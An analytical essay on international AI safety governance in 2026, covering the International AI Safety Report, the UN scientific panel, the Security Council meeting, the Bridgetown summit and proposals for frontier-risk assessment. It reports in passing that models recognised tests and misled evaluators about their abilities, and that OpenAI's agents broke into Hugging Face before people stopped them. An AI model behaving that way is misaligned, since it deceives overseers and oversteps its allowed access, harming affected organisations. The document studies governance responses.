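For 2026, Bengio's team narrowed the report to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. They argued that careful analysis helps most where uncertainty is greatest, and that other bodies, including the UN Panel, could cover AI's wider effects.

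That division of labour is reasonable, but it is also a choice about which harms count. The interim report had a section on the "global AI divide", the unequal spread of AI's benefits and of the means to develop it, and Bengio wanted the next report to cover it in more detail. The 2026 edition mentions unequal adoption but has no section on the divide. Market concentration no longer has its own section either, even though Bengio said in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) that people pay too little attention to the use of AI to create or protect monopolies.

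Governments that put development first have reason to mind these omissions. In a foreword to the 2026 edition, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote that AI safety in the Global South is closely tied to inclusion and that fair access to computing power and data is essential. The chapters that follow mostly cover other topics. The writers' nationalities may not explain this, because the new UN Panel also gave them a reason to specialise.

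The International AI Safety Report reviews existing research and does not test models. It makes no policy recommendations and does not try to weigh all of AI's benefits against its risks. The 2026 edition adds forecasts developed with the Forecasting Research Institute and four scenarios for 2030 from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. This is a small step towards commissioned assessment, because both provided new analysis of a set question. But forecasts collect people's judgements and cannot replace laboratory trials that have not been done.

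### Updates between editions

The first full edition appeared in January 2025. The first Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) followed in October, a short report on the most important changes since then. Bengio wrote in the foreword that significant changes can happen within months, "sometimes weeks", so a yearly publication cannot keep up.

The update reported the length of software tasks that the best AI systems can complete half the time, measured by how long a person would need. Within a year, this rose from 18 minutes to more than two hours. New training methods, which teach models to work through a problem in steps, explained much of the wider progress. The update also covered the consequences of this progress for biological risk, cyber security, jobs and human oversight of AI.

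The International AI Safety Report qualified these results. Some studies had found models that recognised when they were being tested and gave misleading answers about their abilities, but this evidence came mainly from laboratories. Models also did much better on standard tests than on realistic office work.

A second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) followed in November and reviewed ways of managing the risks. Splitting the subject between updates lets a smaller team work quickly. The updates shorten the wait for new evidence, but like the full report they rely on published research, so they cannot cover findings that researchers and companies have not yet published.

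### The February 2026 edition

The 2026 edition came out in February and covers evidence published before December 2025. On biological and chemical weapons, Bengio and colleagues found that AI systems can provide details about pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions. In 2025, several developers released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make such a weapon. This does not show that any novice has made one. The report also says it is hard to tell how much the difficulty of getting materials and equipment still holds attackers back.

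The International AI Safety Report expresses more confidence about cyberattacks, because criminals and state-linked groups already use AI in their operations. In one competition, an AI agent found 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real software. The report says it is uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more from this ability.

On loss of control, the International AI Safety Report judged that current systems "lack the capabilities to pose such risks", but that they were improving in relevant areas such as working without supervision. It also warned, as the UN Panel later did, that models were getting better at recognising tests. The executive summary gives no probability for loss of control or for a biological attack.

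Five months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The incident is consistent with the February judgement, because the report defines loss of control as a situation with no clear path to regaining control, and people did stop the agents. But a reader who remembered only that current systems lacked the capabilities would have been badly prepared for July. The UN Panel's warning that month of a growing risk is also compatible with the February judgement, which described the level of risk in late 2025 rather than its direction.

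The International AI Safety Report also acknowledges that the evidence is uneven. Studies of AI-generated media and software vulnerabilities provide solid data. For dangers that depend on future abilities, researchers use modelling, controlled experiments and theory. By 2030, AI progress could slow down, continue at its present rate or accelerate dramatically. That range is hard to plan around, but a narrower one might have overstated what is known.

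Bengio and colleagues say governments face an "evidence dilemma". If governments act early, they may adopt rules that do not work, but if they wait for proof, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. Bengio and colleagues do not say which mistake is worse, leaving governments to decide where the burden of proof lies.

### Who backed it, and who stayed out

For the 2026 edition, 29 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD each nominated an adviser, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The countries included China but not the United States. The UK government's July 2025 membership list for the report still included a lawyer from the US Department of Commerce. Bengio has said the US commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version.

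It is not clear why. The US may have disliked the content, or it may not have wanted to be involved in another international AI project. SpaceDaily reported that Michael Kratsios, the head of the US delegation to the New Delhi summit, said later that month, "We totally reject global governance of AI". That objection fits the Safety Report as poorly as it fits the UN Panel.

Under the report's disclaimer, the text does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that backed it, so China did not endorse the passage on loss of control by nominating an adviser. For the same reason, the US could not stop publication by leaving. The report still had American expertise after the US left, since many of the writers work at American universities and the largest American AI companies reviewed the draft. But it lost an official in Washington whose job included promoting its findings at home.

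### A temporary host and an uncertain mandate

Mila and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, provide staff for the secretariat. The UK government commissioned the report and owns the copyright, but the licence lets others reuse the text. There seems to be no public budget showing how much each contributes.

The UK government (2025) said it had agreed with the other countries to provide the secretariat until they found "a suitable long-term international home", and that Bengio would remain chair for 2025. The government added in a press release that the choice of home would draw on talks on the UN's Global Digital Compact and within the network of safety institutes. Bengio also chaired the 2026 edition, and the secretariat has not moved. By early December 2026, no permanent host or third edition appears to have been announced.

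The Safety Report is therefore only partly a standing mechanism. It has a secretariat and a regular group of advisers, but no founding text guarantees the next edition. The Bletchley countries agreed to support a report, and the UK has continued the work from one edition to the next. A British government with other priorities or a tighter budget could end the report without asking the other 28 countries.

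Britain could also influence the content. Its secretariat advises the chair on whom to appoint and how to make the text suit policymakers. It also coordinates the edits after the government nominees have commented. As of July 2025, one of those nominees was the chief scientific adviser of the ministry that supports the report. Bengio wrote in 2024 that the UK had agreed to the scientists' complete independence. There is no sign that it has broken this promise, but the promise depends on the goodwill of one government.

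### One chair for two bodies

Giving one scientist the final say lets the writers finish on time, prevents governments from holding out for weaker wording, and makes it clear who is responsible. But a reader who distrusts Bengio has little reason to trust the report. He has strong public views on AI risk and told Transformer, speaking as a researcher and not as chair, that an international agreement is in countries' rational interest.

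Whether the chair's views affect the findings is harder to judge. Seoighe's complaint about the tone suggests that they might. The 2026 statement that current systems lack the capabilities for loss of control is evidence against this, because a chair determined to raise alarm would not have let it through. He probably has the most influence over the scope and the choice of writers, where a preference would not be obvious in any one sentence.

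Since March 2026, Bengio has also been co-chair of the UN Panel, where he does not have the final say. The two bodies are also linked through Amandeep Singh Gill, who coordinates the Panel's secretariat and was the UN's nominee to the Safety Report's advisory panel in July 2025.

Bengio helps lead both projects, so he can keep them from duplicating work. The Panel also gained a chair who had already led a large assessment of the same subject. But when the two bodies agree about loss of control, governments should not count this as two independent confirmations. Both draw on much of the same published research, so an error in that research, or a blind spot of Bengio's, could appear in both.

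This also weakens the case for keeping a separate scientist-led report alongside the UN's, because that case rests partly on the value of a second opinion. If Bengio left both posts at once, or lost the confidence of an important government, both bodies would suffer. Appointing a Safety Report co-chair who had different views on AI risk and no role at the UN would reduce the dependence on him, though co-chairs who shared the final decision would need a rule for settling disagreements.

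## Where governments debate the findings

In July 2026 the UN Panel reported that engineers lack reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems. Governments decide what happens to such a finding next. Over the following five months they discussed it, or the danger behind it, in Geneva, New York, Bridgetown and Shenzhen. No rule required them to respond to it in any of those places, and most of the forums could not have asked the scientists for more.

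### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The Panel presented its report on 6 July, at the opening of the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. According to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*, the Dialogue's purpose is "to discuss international cooperation, share best practices and lessons learned" and to hold open discussions on AI governance, which are meant to help AI serve the UN's development goals and help close digital divides. The stated purpose does not call for delegates to reach a conclusion about a risk or give them the power to order a study of one.

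Two UN ambassadors, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, chaired the Dialogue. The organisers built the programme around four clusters of topics:

- AI's opportunities and its social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications
- bridging the AI divide
- safe, secure and trustworthy AI
- human rights and human oversight of AI

Each cluster had its own plenary, and the two days also included the opening, the Panel's presentation and a plenary for companies and civil society, so safety got less than half a day.

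The six months of preparations involved more than the usual participants in AI diplomacy. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, report that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent more than any other type of contributor. All 193 member states were invited to the meeting, which Tanner and colleagues describe as the first on AI at which all of them sat at the same table, but delegations came from 163 countries. They included more than 60 ministers, and about 3,000 people took part overall, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Berliner Zeitung reports that Guterres later said 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in a debate on AI before.

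The United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who spoke about AI adoption, economic growth and protecting liberty. Aneja and Gupta overstate the case when they write of an American absence, but her speech committed the United States to very little. The European Union's representative, Roberto Viola, asked for a credible and independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom.

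### What the co-chairs wrote down

The Dialogue produced a summary by its two co-chairs and no negotiated text. In it they observed four areas of "emerging convergence", which UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

- AI holds great promise if people weigh its opportunities against its risks and if countries build capacity as well as gaining access.
- Divides in computing power, data and skills persist, and closing them takes sustained investment and cooperation.
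- Human rights, and above all the protection of children, need attention throughout the life of an AI system.
- No government or company can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to work on it together.

Safe, secure and trustworthy AI is the only one of the four clusters without a clear counterpart on this list, and none of the list's four points mentions frontier models, loss of control or engineered pathogens. The Panel's finding about control was presented on the first day of the meeting, but the co-chairs did not include it among the points on which they saw governments converging.

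This may reflect the membership, since most member states are developing countries and funding for computing power and skills is their natural common ground. It may also reflect the mandate, which names development goals and digital divides as the purpose of the talks. A list of agreements would also leave out loss of control if delegates had discussed it at length and disagreed. It isn't possible to tell from the list which of these explanations is right.

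In UN practice, chairs write a summary on their own responsibility. Governments do not negotiate it or vote on it, so it binds nobody, and any state can say that it never held a view the summary reports. But no state can block a sentence either. López and Tammsaar were therefore free to put a contested point about frontier AI next to the agreed ones and say which side had argued what. Their list of convergences keeps to points that hardly anyone would dispute, so it reads much like a text that governments had adopted by consensus.

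According to the summary, the second Dialogue will also coincide with a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact when it meets in New York in May 2027. Participants in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues pointed out that the Dialogue's mandate covers no meetings after that one, while the Panel's members serve three-year terms. Unless the General Assembly renews the Dialogue, the Panel could publish a report in 2028 with no Dialogue to present it to.

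Aneja and Gupta, of the research group Digital Futures Lab, think the format is too weak. They argue that the UN lacks the authority to turn a dialogue into enforceable commitments, and that researchers and affected communities documented many of the harms under discussion years ago. They want the Dialogue to separate questions that still need debate from well-documented harms, and to use those harms to set expectations for companies, such as mandatory disclosures and enforceable red lines. They also suggest tools that governments could use without waiting for the US government, including procurement standards and incident reporting.

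The practical tools look more achievable than the red lines. But the sorting rule is awkward for catastrophic risk, because a harm with many documented victims would go straight to the list for action, while loss of control would stay on the list for debate until something had gone badly wrong.

### The Security Council meeting of 23 September

Between July and September the subject changed, largely because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, counted 135 countries that mentioned AI in their General Assembly speeches in September, compared with about 50 a year earlier and three in 2017. He gave the figures in an interview with Goldberg, in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*.

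On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a call to control frontier models, including through mandatory testing before release and evaluation by independent experts. Twenty-two leaders signed it, but the leaders of the United States and China did not, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*. Two days later the Security Council held a high-level meeting on AI and international security. Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the meeting, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

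Bengio named catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control as three threats. He asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared system for reporting incidents. This was much blunter than anything on the Geneva list.

Sam Altman of OpenAI said companies should not build systems unless they can give strong evidence that people can align them, monitor them and keep them safe. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted common standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, and a way for states to assess frontier systems and verify each other's commitments.

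Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, whose company was the victim of the July incident, suggested requiring companies to share the full records of what their agents did. He also warned against fear-based accounts of AI and said the greatest danger was asymmetry, both between attackers and defenders and between a few countries and the rest. He proposed more open-source AI as the remedy. Someone who puts catastrophic risk first would worry that this gives attackers the same abilities.

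All four wanted better information about incidents, which is useful agreement from people who disagree about much else. But three of the four run American AI companies. The Council heard detailed accounts from insiders and had no independent test results to compare them with.

The Security Council is the strongest forum in the UN. It is permanent, its decisions can bind every member state, and it can discuss the military uses of AI that the Panel and the Global Dialogue must leave out. It could ask for an assessment, but any one of its five permanent members, which include the United States and China, can veto a resolution. Xinhua reports no decision from the September meeting, and nothing requires the Council to return to the subject.

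### Bridgetown and the framework within a year

Gill told Goldberg that the September speeches and concern over AI models hacking into websites prompted the special summit in Barbados on 23 November. The organisers did not plan a negotiated outcome, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. They expected a senior American diplomat, Chinese experts, and ministers from Finland and Norway to attend. They held one roundtable on managing risk and another on access and inclusion.

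At the close, Guterres asked member states to develop "a globally inclusive and principles-based multilateral framework for AI risk management" within a year. Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* quotes him as wanting "independent and credible oversight" behind it. dpa-AFX quotes a more modest request from the same appearance, that states "begin discussions" on a framework. A year is a short time to finish negotiating a framework. After the Global Digital Compact, member states took eleven months just to agree on how the Panel and the Dialogue would work, and neither has any power over companies.

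The word "oversight" could mean anything from a published checklist to inspectors with keys to the building. Gill's account points to something light. He described common features that countries could adopt while making different choices:

- a shared understanding of new risks, with common terms
- evaluations whose results other countries can compare
- openness about serious incidents and near misses
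- stronger national capacity to test AI systems
- safeguards that work across borders and that independent parties can verify

Guterres also ruled out a one-size-fits-all approach in his opening speech (WAM, 2026). Berliner Zeitung adds that he wants independent experts to examine advanced AI models. Together, these remarks describe a plan for national systems whose results other countries can use, rather than for a world inspectorate. Gill has said that the framework is neither a treaty nor a regulation. In these remarks, neither man said who would decide which evaluators count as independent, or what would happen if a company refused them access.

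A framework that relies on national capacity will work very differently from country to country. Gill cites a count of about 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones. For years to come, national testing of frontier models would in practice mean testing by a few rich countries, unless the others pool their efforts or have a say in the questions the tests address.

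The summit's own text, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The summit met because agents had slipped out of control, and the Barbadian Prime Minister, Mia Mottley, said participants had also urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control.

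Gill had wanted the wider scope. He told Goldberg that risks arise wherever people deploy AI without adequate safeguards or an understanding of local conditions, not only at the frontier. He was right, and the wider scope gave every country a reason to attend, but it also grouped very different problems together. Vukosi Marivate, a member of the UN Panel, told the summit that models perform much worse in African languages and Caribbean creoles, and a Panel paper stressed the value of testing in local languages. This is a safety problem, because a safeguard that nobody has tried in a language may well fail in it. But finding that failure requires a very different test from the one for an agent that hides its actions from its operators.

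Mottley only partly fits the development-first camp. She wants every country to be able to build and use AI on its own terms, but in the same speech she said that an AI company should pay if its agent hacks a bank in Barbados, and that her government should buy only systems it can switch off.

Funding and leadership are both uncertain. Guterres has proposed a fund for AI capacity-building with initial pledges of about three billion dollars, but the closing declaration names no donors. His term ends in December 2026. Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi”* reports that he will advise his successor to pay particular attention to the control of AI, but the successor may set other priorities.

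### The World AI Cooperation Organization

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) has the firmest legal basis of the new groupings outside the UN. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, and Guterres attended the ceremony. The agreement makes it an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Its job is to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction" (EIN Presswire, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026).

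China's legislature ratified the WAICO agreement in November, and a Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that the organization now had 38 founding members, according to *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (Mchunu, 2026). The source is a personal blog relaying a ministry briefing, so the number is uncertain. If it is right, nine countries have joined the original 29. Guo also said that China was taking the lead in ratifying, which suggests that other founders had not yet done so.

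Guo named practical cooperation and capacity-building in the Global South as the focus. Safety is among the stated aims, but the published descriptions of the agreement mention no scientific body, no testing and no duty to respond to anyone's findings. In a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues, some experts thought WAICO was mostly for show and suggested that Chinese companies had done more for poorer countries by releasing open-source models. The discussion took place a week after the signing, which is early to judge a treaty organisation.

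The same experts worried that WAICO and Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing supplies of chips and minerals, would split the world into two camps. Not every government has chosen between them. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in late June and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later.

### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

Trump and Xi set up a dialogue on AI in late September but did not agree on its name. The White House calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, as Berkowitz reported, while the Chinese Foreign Ministry calls it the China-US AI Dialogue.

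The US and Chinese governments have discussed AI at least twice, but there is no clear public record of their AI dialogue meeting as a separate body. On 24 September, just before the leaders' agreement became public, China's Commerce Ministry said that the two sides had already held a "first dialogue" on AI during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The next exchange was due in November. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November and, according to the Chinese account, pledged more cooperation. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* describes a leaders' meeting without a major breakthrough and mentions no separate session of officials on AI.

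The planned channel for reporting serious incidents is the most concrete part, and several analysts have pointed out how much it would need to work. Suppose an American company's AI agent escaped during a test and shut down a hospital in China. The company would have to notice, and American rules would have to require it to tell its government. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says both countries need such reporting rules at home before they can notify each other. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be, and probably give the task to technical staff. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm.

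The Chinese side would also have to believe what it heard. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes Christopher LaRoche, who wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that it was unclear how either government could assure the other that such an attack was not deliberate. An assessment by people both sides trusted would be valuable then, but the public terms of the dialogue do not provide for one.

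The US-China dialogue is the least representative of the forums, with only two members, but they are the two governments that matter most for frontier AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks could cover uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. These topics are close to the catastrophe-first agenda that the Geneva list left out. Two governments that fear each other's mistakes do not need to find common ground with 191 others first. But a country like Barbados, which an uncontrollable agent could also harm, has no seat and may never learn what the two sides told each other.

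Beijing, unlike Washington, says the bilateral talks should go along with a central role for the UN. At Shenzhen, Trump again opposed global rules for AI while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said at a panel discussion that September's limited results may already be close to the most the relationship can bear.

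### The Paris Call and Britain's plan for the G20

The Paris Call for AI Security came out of a summit hosted by French President Emmanuel Macron. It is a statement that leaders and companies sign, and no account of it mentions a secretariat or regular meetings. In his video message to Bridgetown, Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed. He also argued that companies should have to accept its principles before they can sell in a market.

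That last idea would give the text some force without a new international body. Mottley's demand for an off switch as a condition of purchase works the same way. Both would depend on how much companies want the customer's business, so a condition set by the European Union would have more effect than one set by Barbados.

Britain's plan is more ambitious. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee in November that he wants to use the British presidency of the Group of 20 (G20), a club of large economies, to negotiate a global agreement on AI. The Associated Press reports that he wants leaders to ratify it at their summit in Manchester in November 2027. Gill gives the date as December.

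The G20 has an advantage over the Finnish–Norwegian call because the United States and China are both members. But it works by consensus, so Trump could block an agreement by refusing to sign it. Burnham described his aim as keeping humans in control of the technology. According to Bessent, the American and Chinese leaders have both endorsed something similar for military decisions, so a short text on human control may be possible. A text that required independent testing would face the objection Trump has made all year.

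The G20 has no permanent secretariat and its presidency passes to another country every year, so the work stops if Britain's successor loses interest. Most of the 163 countries that came to Geneva would also have no seat of their own in Manchester, although the African Union and the European Union are G20 members.

### Who can order an assessment

| Forum | Continuing mandate on AI | Can it order an assessment? | Must it answer one? |
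|---|---|---|---|
| Global Dialogue | One more session, in May 2027 | No | No |
| General Assembly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Security Council | Permanent body, no regular item on AI | Yes, subject to the veto | No |
| Bridgetown summit | No | No | No |
| WAICO | Yes, under its founding agreement | No power published | No duty published |
| US–China dialogue | Yes, but only in outline | Only if both agree | No |
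| Paris Call | None known | No | No |
| G20 | Yearly summit, with AI at the presidency's choice | It can ask other organisations for one | No |

The last column is discouraging, but scientists do not always need a forum to reach lawmakers. Experts in a discussion held by Tanner and colleagues noted that the Safety Report's three classes of risk now appear in Chinese AI law. California's rules on reporting AI incidents also draw on the report. Officials in both places had no duty to respond to it, but they were writing rules and found its categories useful. This is probably the more common way for a finding to have an effect. It works best in governments that are already writing such rules, and poorly for a finding that no powerful government welcomes.

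The General Assembly stands out in the table because it wrote the Panel's mandate and can rewrite it, and no single state has a veto there. In February it approved the Panel's members over American opposition. It will hold an informal plenary on responsible AI on 15 December 2026, which Biometric Update describes as a way to build political support before the New York session in May. Informal meetings adopt no resolutions, so delegates can at most find out who would support one.

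In September, Singapore's Foreign Minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN framework convention on AI safeguards, and 58 legislators from 36 countries have since asked the Assembly to open negotiations on it. Balakrishnan suggested starting with scientific cooperation on comparable tests and on incident reports. The Assembly could order this work much sooner than it could agree on a convention, but it would have to find funding because the Panel has no research budget.

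## Proposals for a dedicated workstream on frontier risk

No one at the UN is currently responsible for commissioning new technical work on catastrophic risk, so if the General Assembly wanted such work, it would first have to decide who should commission it. The UN Panel reviews existing research across all of non-military AI, and the Global Dialogue discusses the Panel's findings. Since 2023, researchers have proposed several ways to give frontier risk its own experts. Most of these proposals would produce a faster or more focused review of existing research, but leave any new experiments that are needed to others.

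### A group of experts or a budget for tests

A workstream could be a group of experts who work only on frontier risk, or it could also have a budget to commission tests. The budget would matter if, for example, a study of whether AI helps novices make a pathogen was too small to rule out chance. Experts without a budget could point out the problem but couldn't commission a larger study.

None of the UN Panel's seven working groups is devoted to frontier risk. The Panel could probably set up an expert group on the subject without outside approval, since its members chose the existing groups themselves. Commissioning tests would require a research budget and probably a new mandate from the General Assembly.

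There are cheaper ways to get new evidence. In Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk*, Eleonore Fournier-Tombs of the United Nations University describes how other UN bodies gather it. Some assess the whole world at once, and some go country by country, as the UN does for famine. Others ask governments to submit self-assessments, or publish data and leave the analysis to governments. She suggests that the Panel start with a global review and later draw on outside observatories, such as the OECD's, or on self-assessments by national AI institutes. She also wants a method the Panel can repeat every year, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a policy has reduced a risk.

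This approach suits harms that occur where people use AI. Fournier-Tombs reasons that a country with little AI adoption has little AI risk. That may be true of an unfair welfare algorithm, but an epidemic that starts abroad can spread to a country that uses little AI. A country assessing itself would also learn little about a model that only its developer can examine.

### The Commission on Frontier AI

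*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) set out one of the earliest detailed designs, an intergovernmental Commission on Frontier AI modelled partly on the UN's climate panel. The commission would build expert consensus on the opportunities and risks of advanced AI. Its subjects would include sustainable development and the effects of regulation on innovation as well as dangerous capabilities. Its main decision-making bodies would have broad geographic representation, and its working groups would consist mainly of scientists. A clear buffer would separate these scientists from policymakers who act on their states' interests.

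They recognised that the Commission would have little research to review. It could hold conferences and workshops and publish research agendas to attract scientists to neglected questions. It could also write a conceptual framework so that people in different fields used the same terms. But a research agenda is a weak way to commission work, because it lists gaps without funding the research to fill them.

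Ho and colleagues gave the experimental work to a separate institution, an AI Safety Project, which would give leading researchers computing power and access to advanced models to study how to reduce the risks. Together the two bodies could come close to commissioned assessment if the Commission identified a gap and the Project ran the experiment. They also warn that the Project could struggle to get enough access to models, and that moving safety researchers out of the leading companies might not be worthwhile.

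Five of the paper's eleven authors worked at or for Google DeepMind or OpenAI. The warning about moving safety researchers was reasonable because they were scarce in 2023, but it also suited the companies that employed them. Anyone worried about capture by developers would want people without that interest to make this decision.

Ho and colleagues thought the aim of their proposed Commission was worthwhile in most circumstances, but they doubted that the Commission could build scientific consensus, especially if it sought broad political representation. They suggested that less formal advisory panels might keep up better with the technology. Yoshua Bengio, a co-author, took charge of a similar effort, the Safety Report, a few months later.

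### One track or two

A year later, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks*, argued that no single body could meet every demand. The paper grew out of a workshop that the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, held with the University of Oxford. Its 24 authors saw several conflicts:

- Governments are more likely to accept a finding if they took part in producing it, but their participation slows the work.
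- A report limited to advanced AI can go deeper, but many countries worry more about missing the technology's benefits.
- Peer-reviewed research is more reliable, but the newest evidence often has not been through peer review or belongs to companies.

They therefore proposed two reports. The UN would produce a broad report on benefits and risks over several years, and member states would help write it. A second report would come out at least once a year and cover only the risks of advanced AI. Independent academics would control its text, and governments would have a limited role, such as endorsing the list of questions. Because governments would not help draft it, the academics could include forecasts and scenarios, which are easy to politicise.

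The faster report would still "synthesize existing research rather than conduct new studies". It would have reached governments sooner than a UN report written over several years, but it could not have filled gaps in the research.

Choosing a host was the hardest part. Pouget and colleagues liked the network of AI safety institutes for its technical knowledge but thought its membership too small and too wealthy. They also thought the network would strongly resist political disputes because its members were on friendly terms, a judgement that looks less secure since the United States declined to back the 2026 Safety Report. The OECD had experience producing annual technical reports, but most of its members were rich countries. The International Science Council, a non-governmental organisation linking scientific bodies around the world, did best on independence and global reach, but its funding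 often came project by project.

They advised against the UN as host because its staff would have many other AI subjects to cover and it lacked a secretariat with as much technical expertise as Britain's. But they thought a UN-led scientific report would probably be the most viable option if governments could sustain only one process.

Governments followed about half of this plan. They kept the fast, independent report but gave it no permanent host institution. At the UN, they chose a report by independent experts over one written with member states. Pouget and colleagues had warned that a UN process led only by scientists could dilute the material on risk and lose the political support that comes from involving member states.

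The objection about duplication is stronger now than in 2024, because the Safety Report and the UN Panel overlap and Bengio helps lead both. Pouget and colleagues expected some overlap and recommended a written agreement between the two hosts, joint events and shared advisers, but did not suggest a shared chair. They wanted to keep the reports otherwise separate, so that a delay at the UN would not hold up the independent report and nobody would press the scientists to make their findings match.

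The next design, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), put frontier risk inside the UN Panel. It recommended four working groups of 15 to 20 experts each, including one on AI capabilities and risks. This group would agree on a definition of risk that included malicious use and loss of control, and suggest thresholds for judging capabilities. Britain's AI Security Institute would provide the vice-chair on behalf of the wider network, which would make it easier to combine the group's work with the Safety Report. Robert Trager also co-wrote the 2023 and 2024 papers, so the three designs are not fully independent of one another.

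Each working group would issue a report, an update six months later, and ad hoc reports on urgent subjects. Governments and the Panel's central expert committee could ask for an ad hoc report, but the working group's chair would decide whether to write one. This comes closer to writing reports on commission than the 2023 and 2024 designs do. The experts would collect and summarise existing information but not order new tests.

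The General Assembly would elect 40 states to an advisory council. Each region would get three or four seats, and the remaining 20 to 25 would be open to any state, with an understanding that the leading AI countries should have a place. Any member could add a dissenting footnote to the annual report, but changing the report's wording would require the support of two-thirds of the council, or 27 states.

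The working groups could publish their drafts before the council reviewed the annual report. A large majority of governments could then soften the report but could not keep the working groups' findings secret. Anyone could compare the drafts with the report to see what the governments had changed, which is impossible with the UN Panel's single agreed text.

Morse and colleagues took more care to prevent capture than the Assembly did. Their expert committee would exclude anyone who currently works in industry or government, or earns significant consulting income from either. Each working group could include up to three people with industry ties, because they know the newest systems. Companies would also have an advisory council, which could comment on drafts and add a footnote if its members were unanimous. Companies would still have considerable access, but the footnotes would let readers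 see some of their objections.

The main drawback is the number of people required. The expert committee and working groups would need roughly 75 to 100, compared with 40 on the panel the Assembly created, and three advisory councils would also need staff.

Two annual reviews of much the same literature are hard to justify for long. The case for two tracks would be much stronger if one body reviewed existing research and the other could commission the research that was missing.

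### Common tests instead of another report

Governments could also agree on how to test frontier models and let existing institutions do the testing. In January 2026, six months before the first Global Dialogue, Camelli and de Mooij proposed in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that states negotiate a Global AI Governance Roadmap with six annexes. Both work at New York University, and Norway paid for the paper.

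The first annex, a Global Frontier AI Evaluation Framework, would set common testing methods, shared risk categories, disclosure thresholds and minimum transparency rules. The UN Panel and national regulators would develop it together. The other annexes would cover subjects such as access to computing power and the use of AI by public administrations. Including these subjects would give governments that put development first a reason to negotiate, and would keep frontier risk from taking over the agenda.

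The process would take 24 months. Governments would spend the first six months consulting and agreeing on the structure of the Roadmap. For the next year they would hold discussions based on technical briefs from the Panel, including some on safety thresholds and ways of testing models. They would use the last six months to draft and negotiate a text for the General Assembly.

Neither UN body has the mandate for the proposed work. Camelli and de Mooij describe the Panel as collecting and validating safety data and defining evaluation protocols, but its mandate under the resolution is only to assess existing research. They also acknowledge that the Assembly designed the Global Dialogue as a "non-negotiating format", which makes it an odd forum for negotiating a Roadmap. Counting from January 2026, the process would end in early 2028, after the last Dialogue now planned.

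Money is also a problem. Camelli and de Mooij point out that the UN gave the Dialogue no new regular budget, so it depends on voluntary contributions and help from existing organisations. Diplomats could write a testing framework with that support, but the tests themselves would still need funding.

Camelli and de Mooij respond to the concern about duplication by saying that fragmentation is the problem they want to solve. They cite counts of 2,220 AI governance initiatives worldwide and 118 countries that take part in none of the international ones. They expect resistance from supporters of the Hiroshima Process, in which the Group of Seven (G7) rich democracies agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers, so they propose to build on such efforts and present the UN framework as a complement. That may satisfy diplomats, but a safety institute would still have more work unless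 the UN accepted its existing test methods.

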